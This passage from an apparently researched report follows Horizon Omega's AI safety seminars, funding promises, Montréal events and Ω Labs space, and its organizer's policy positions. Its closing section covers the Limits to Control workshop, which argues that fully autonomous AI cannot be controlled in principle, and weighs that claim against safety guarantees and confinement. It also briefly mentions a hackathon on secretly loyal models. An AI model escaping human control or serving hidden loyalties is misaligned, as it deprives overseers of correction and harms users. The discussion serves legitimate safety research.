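In its October 2025 funding proposal, HΩ reported about 600 RSVPs "over the past year", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Even if all 249 RSVPs from 2025 fell within that year, the last few talks of 2024 would have needed about 350 more. The figure makes more sense as a total since the launch. The series had held three of its 2025 talks by the end of September, and if each drew that year's average number of RSVPs, the total would have been about 615.

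The proposal's claim of "steady growth" was true of subscribers, but RSVPs per talk fell by about a third between 2024 and 2025. Bengio's talk may have raised the 2024 average.

RSVPs overstate the audience, since only 15 to 25 people attended live. According to the proposal, each recording also got 80 to 200 views within 90 days, but most of those viewers probably did not watch for long. In 2024 the recordings had about 900 views and 76 hours of watch time, or roughly five minutes per view. On 23 February 2026, Lummis, posting as Orpheus, shared 18 talks on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Nearly all the posts had a score of two points, and only two had comments.

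A live audience of 20 is respectable for a technical seminar, and a half-hour discussion works better with 20 people than with 200. But the series reaches a small group of specialists, and there is little evidence that it has drawn many outsiders to the field.

### Funding and the promises for 2026

The October 2025 proposal offered donors three levels of activity. With no money, the seminars would continue sporadically. With $10,000, HΩ would commit to one every month, at about $830 each, less than the $1,000 a month LTFF paid in 2024. With $30,000, it would add the other projects in the table below.

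Horizon Omega did not give the amount it secured for 2026, so it is unclear which of these commitments it took on. The evidence up to about June 2026 is as follows:

| Goal for 2026 | Budget required | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 monthly seminars | $10,000 | Up to six identifiable talks |
| A structured debate with a published write-up | $30,000 | Unconfirmed |
| Four mixers with short talks and one-on-one meetings | $30,000 | Unconfirmed |
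| A hub for papers, code and talks at guaranteedsafe.ai | $30,000 | Launch unconfirmed; Moon's event page links to HΩ's own site |
| A part-time second organizer | $30,000 | Unconfirmed; Lummis still sent the May invitation |

The six talks are Singh's, Moon's and four that Lummis posted in February that are in neither annual review. The count is uncertain because some of those four may date from the end of 2025 and there may have been other talks in 2026.

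Several of these promises had been made before. Horizon Events had planned mixers and sessions for debate and criticism for the second half of 2024. That December, Lummis moved the debate and the mixers to 2025 and added a bibliography at guaranteedsafe.ai to the plan. All three reappeared in the plan for 2026. A hub or a mixer would be convenient, but the debate matters more because the seminars mostly host people who work on these methods, while Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds made their objections elsewhere.

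## Montréal community work and public positions, 2025 to 2026

While the online seminars ran at half their planned pace in 2025, Lummis and HΩ's volunteers built a programme in Montréal. It started with aisafetymontreal.org, a directory of the city's AI safety research institutes, student groups and meetups, which Horizon Omega (2025) publicized on Bluesky on 4 July. Regular evening events began in September.

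### Talks, a reading group and a newsletter

By the end of the year, Horizon Omega had run 18 talks and workshops, a hackathon and eight coworking sessions, and reported 218 registered participants. If that figure totals registrations for the talks, workshops and hackathon, those events averaged 11 or 12 registrations each. If it counts each person once, the average was probably higher, since regulars would have registered for several events.

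The subjects ranged more widely than those of the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars. Samuel Gélineau presented a side project that verifies a toy neural network, and Taylor Lynn Curtis, a misinformation researcher at Mila, spoke about persuasive AI. Another evening was about whether AI systems can be conscious. Emma Kondrup compared present fears about AI with past panics over cars, radio and television, and asked whether AI is really an exception, as most members of the group assume.

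In October 2025, Lummis described themselves on Manifund as the organizer of a Montréal group with about 1,600 "nominal" members. AI Safety Montréal runs its Meetup group in partnership with the AI Governance & Safety network of Canada, and notes that the group used to host events by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Many members therefore probably joined for the institute's events, and the 218 registrations are a better guide to how many people took an active interest.

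Lummis also described themselves there as co-curator of Mila's AI safety reading group, which met every two weeks and had authors present their own papers. Lummis did not say when the group started or whether it was connected to the one they ran with David Krueger in 2018.

Horizon Omega (HΩ) next announced a monthly bilingual newsletter covering events, opportunities, policy, research and culture. The announcement, *Introducing the Montréal AI safety, ethics, governance newsletter*, is undated but was online by 15 April 2026. HΩ probably published it that year, since its review of 2025 does not mention the project. HΩ justified the newsletter by the city's lack of a central source of information, although it had launched a website for that purpose at most nine months earlier. A newsletter can still reach people who would not think to check a directory.

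### How Ω Labs came about

On 21 October 2025, Lummis (2025) listed 12 AI safety coworking spaces on Bluesky, in cities from London and Berkeley to Cape Town and Moscow, and added, "Let's have one for Montréal?" The local group relied on borrowed rooms then and through the following winter and spring. The *Montréal AI safety, ethics, and governance* calendar for April 2026 included a talk at the Université du Québec à Montréal on sandboxing, which means confining an AI agent to limit the damage it can do. Two people attended *AI Safety Coworking & Bouldering*, where participants paid about $13 to enter a climbing gym, worked in its café and climbed between sessions.

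Ω Labs opened on Saint-Denis Street on 1 May 2026, a little over six months after Lummis's post. It has room for 8 to 10 people to work and 20 to attend an event. HΩ had not included a permanent space in its commitments for 2026, and at the end of 2025 it had no funding for its Montréal work.

In the opening announcement, Lummis, signing as Orpheus, argued that a shared space would help people in the field find, trust and work with one another. Lummis also expected it to make events cheaper to run by providing a venue, a calendar and practical help, and to support individuals who wanted to contribute to AI safety. The space could adapt to the community, Lummis wrote, because its members would govern and sustain it. Lummis also called Montréal an important city for the field.

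The argument about events is the easiest to accept, because organizers had been looking for rooms one at a time. The argument about trust and collaboration matters more. It responds to the worry that the city's organizations were close to each other but did not form a community, which was behind *Quel rôle pour Montréal en sûreté de l'IA?*, a discussion that drew 17 people that spring. People from Mila, HΩ and the student groups can have lunch together in a shared room, but HΩ has not reported any joint projects that started there.

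Members govern Ω Labs through monthly meetings. Memberships and donations funded it when it opened, and by November 2026 HΩ also cited grants in its event listings, without naming the grantmakers. The announcement did not include the membership fee or the number of members. Trajectory Labs, the Toronto space on Lummis's list, reported that more than 30 practitioners had 24-hour access and that membership was free. Ω Labs is much smaller. Relying on members' contributions gives them a reason to help run it, but a fee could discourage students.

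Much of the early programme was informal. The first paper discussion was meant to begin a biweekly series, but Luma's *AI Events* still listed the second, on deepfakes, as upcoming in June. Lummis presented again at Ω Labs' *AI Safety Papers We Love #3*, on how AI can damage people's knowledge and reasoning. At a show-and-tell evening, Ω Labs offered five people five minutes each, plus questions, and welcomed unfinished work and dead ends. This format suits a small group well because an independent researcher who is stuck may get more from ten minutes with peers than from another lecture.

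Ω Labs also served as a local site for hackathons that other organizations ran, so participants could join an international event that HΩ didn't have to design. The *Secret Loyalties Hackathon*, scheduled at Ω Labs for 24 to 26 July 2026 with Apart Research and Formation Research, was about models deliberately made to serve a particular person, company or state without telling users. *The Secure Program Synthesis Hackathon* was closer to the seminars' subject. Its tracks included tools for extracting formal specifications from documents and old code, and ways to check that a specification is right. Andrew Dickson expected AI to help with these parts of a safety proof last.

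### The programme in November and December 2026

The late 2026 listings were mainly about Canadian policy and the risks of very advanced AI. As of mid-November, upcoming events included *Middle Powers' Paths to AI Governance*, a workshop Étienne Langlois was to lead on how Canada could best use its policy levers. Langlois was also to lead *How to Find Your Place in AI Safety*, where participants would draft a "career memo" on their strengths, options and constraints, then exchange comments in small groups. The listings also included a community lunch, with sandwiches provided by Ω Labs, followed by an afternoon of coworking.

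Sonya Palkhivala, a Concordia University student, was to present *Swift to harbor*, on the economics of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The session covered when rapid AI progress should continue and when it should stop, drawing on papers by Nick Bostrom and Charles I. Jones, and included a "sprint-then-pause" strategy. Lummis, who had shared a call for an outright prohibition a year earlier, co-hosted the session.

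Two expert talks were still to come on 26 November. Ω Labs' *Lunch talk* with Jane Valentine of SecureBio was about how AI and laboratory automation could speed up biological accidents and attacks as well as useful research. Ω Labs' *Expert talk* with Kathrin Gardhouse of The Future Society started from the problem that governments cannot check leading AI developers' claims about how they build and use their models, and was about what Canada could contribute to such checks. Possible methods include testing the models, tracking AI chips, inspecting facilities and using cryptographic proofs about what a model can do or what computers are running. Verification here means confirming that a developer is telling the truth, whereas in the seminars it usually means proving something about a system. A government would also need this confirmation before relying on a developer's safety proof.

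The newest listings, from early December, continued both themes. At Ω Labs' *Lunch talk*, Cédric Invernizzi, head of the arms control unit at Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland, is to draw lessons for AI from the control of biological and chemical weapons. In *Superintelligence Within a Year?*, Langlois is to present the case for very short timelines, starting from a remark on 16 November by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on OpenAI's board, that there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. Participants will then spend half an hour considering what they believe and whether to change their plans. A second career workshop follows on 16 December.

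The largest event is the Montréal part of the AI Alignment Foundation's *AI Alignment Hackathon*, due to run from 7 to 12 December. Teams of one to three people will build experiments on how to keep AI aligned as it starts to improve itself. Montréal participants will compete online for a share of US$2,000 in prizes and can work together at Ω Labs, which will open on request after the first day. Fourteen people have signed up.

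The other listings had between one and 12 sign-ups, but the room is small and some of the counts date from long before the event. Lummis is listed as a host of five of these nine events, Langlois leads three, and Naïma Hassert is hosting the hackathon with HΩ. In 2024 Horizon Events warned that losing one organizer could stop everything. The Montréal programme now seems less exposed to that risk than the seminars, though Lummis still hosts all three talks by outside experts.

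### Lummis's public positions

Lummis has published little argument of their own about AI policy. Their positions have to be pieced together from short Bluesky posts and the events they chose to hold, and some of the strongest words in those posts belong to other people. The main items from fall 2025 are these:

| Date of post | Subject | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September | International "red lines" for AI | Lummis's summary of a public call |
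| 3 October | Consultation on Canada's AI strategy | Lummis's invitation, with government text |
| 14 October | Montréal meetup on the red lines | Lummis's notice and slides |
| 22 October | Prohibition on superintelligence | The statement's own text |
| 29 October | Launch of Evitable, which campaigns on AI's large-scale harms | Repost |
| 9 November | Event on the federal budget and AI risk | Lummis's event notice |
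| 14 November | Workshop on a citizens' assembly | Lummis's event notice |

Of Lummis's public positions, support for AI red lines has the strongest evidence. Lummis summarized the call for red lines as a demand that governments prohibit the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI in ways that others can verify, with examples including lethal autonomy, help with weapons of mass destruction, and systems that copy themselves. The call sought an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026. Three weeks later, Lummis prepared slides and presented it to the Montréal group. The summary contains no reservations and the effort suggests support, although someone who merely found the call interesting might have done the same.

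The post on superintelligence is more strongly worded but is weaker evidence of Lummis's own views, because Lummis copied its opening, "We call for a prohibition", from the statement without comment. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 1,000 experts and public figures backed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* also names Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, among the signatories. Lummis evidently wanted others to read both calls and probably agreed with them, but did not mention signing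 either.

On Canadian policy, Lummis has mostly encouraged other people to participate. Lummis asked followers to respond to the federal consultation, which was open throughout October 2025. The November workshop was to design a National Citizens' Assembly on Superintelligence, where members of the public would deliberate on the subject. The design work was to start with the assembly's mandate and who should be involved. This fits the superintelligence statement's second condition, since an assembly is one way to find out whether the public supports a technology after hearing the arguments. It is unclear whether the project went further than the workshop.

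The most concrete policy idea came from Horizon Omega (HΩ), which considered, in its plans for 2026, pressing Statistics Canada to measure how organizations govern AI, manage its risks and deal with incidents. It also considered hosting coordination meetings for Canadian AI safety groups. Both depended on money and time. The statistics proposal is less ambitious than a global prohibition, but a small non-profit could plausibly achieve it, and regulators would find the data useful whatever their view of superintelligence.

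### The Limits to Control workshop

From 11 to 13 June 2025, researchers met at the University of Louisville, Kentucky, to discuss whether people can keep control of increasingly autonomous AI. Lummis organized the workshop with Remmelt Ellen and Thibaud Veron, and HΩ facilitated it at its collaborators' request.

Horizon Omega invited people already working on the limits of control to its *Limits to Control Workshop*, including Roman Yampolskiy, Anders Sandberg and Forrest Landry. Yampolskiy had argued in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. Sandberg planned a talk on theoretical limits with a more sceptical subtitle, "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" The Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered the workshop a grant, though most participants were to pay for their own travel.

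Afterwards the participants wrote a public statement. According to Horizon Omega's summary, they argued that as AI approaches full autonomy, reliable control eventually becomes impossible in principle, whether through technical safeguards, oversight or regulation. They called for urgent work to find the thresholds at which this happens, and for a new approach to governance. Horizon Omega attributes the statement to the participants and does not name the signatories, so organizing the workshop is not evidence that Lummis agrees with it.

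The claim seems to contradict the search for safety guarantees, but that depends largely on how its terms are defined. *Limits to Control* defines a fully autonomous AI as a set of artificial components that keeps learning from its environment and maintains itself without needing humans or other living things. To control it, people would have to detect and model its effects, then correct the harmful ones. The paper argues that the AI's components would keep producing new effects, some of them both dangerous to humans and impossible to correct. "Long term" means forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice.

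A guarantee usually covers a shorter period and a narrower system. Suppose an AI makes one important decision a day, and its world model has at most a one in a thousand chance of being wrong each time. The guaranteed probability of safety then falls below 50% in less than two years, according to the formula in the guaranteed safe AI paper. Keeping it above 99% for a century would require an error rate below about one in 3.6 million. With any fixed error rate above zero, the guaranteed probability eventually approaches zero, though this doesn't prove the AI will fail.

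Both claims can therefore be true. Engineers might guarantee that a power-grid controller will stay within safe limits for a year, while nobody could guarantee how a self-sustaining machine ecosystem will behave forever. The claims conflict only if someone expects a proof to keep such a system contained indefinitely. Royce Moon's containment method comes closest to this, but supporters of the impossibility claim would doubt that anyone could confine a superintelligence to the verified software for centuries.

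The impossibility claim also needs more support than a statement from a workshop of researchers who specialize in limits. Ellen's page describes impossibility theorems as something the field aims to discover and verify. When a commenter on *Limits to Control Workshop* asked whether an AI might be motivated to accept human control, someone replying for the workshop welcomed the topic but said that the planned talks focused more on the AI's environment, and that they would not feel safe if control depended on the AI's cooperation. That is a sensible engineering attitude, but it does not show that lasting cooperation is impossible.

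If the claim is right and nobody can ever control a fully autonomous superintelligence, scientists could never properly agree that one was controllable, and the prohibition that Lummis shared would be permanent. But the statement on superintelligence allows for such an agreement, and research on guarantees is one way to look for grounds for it.
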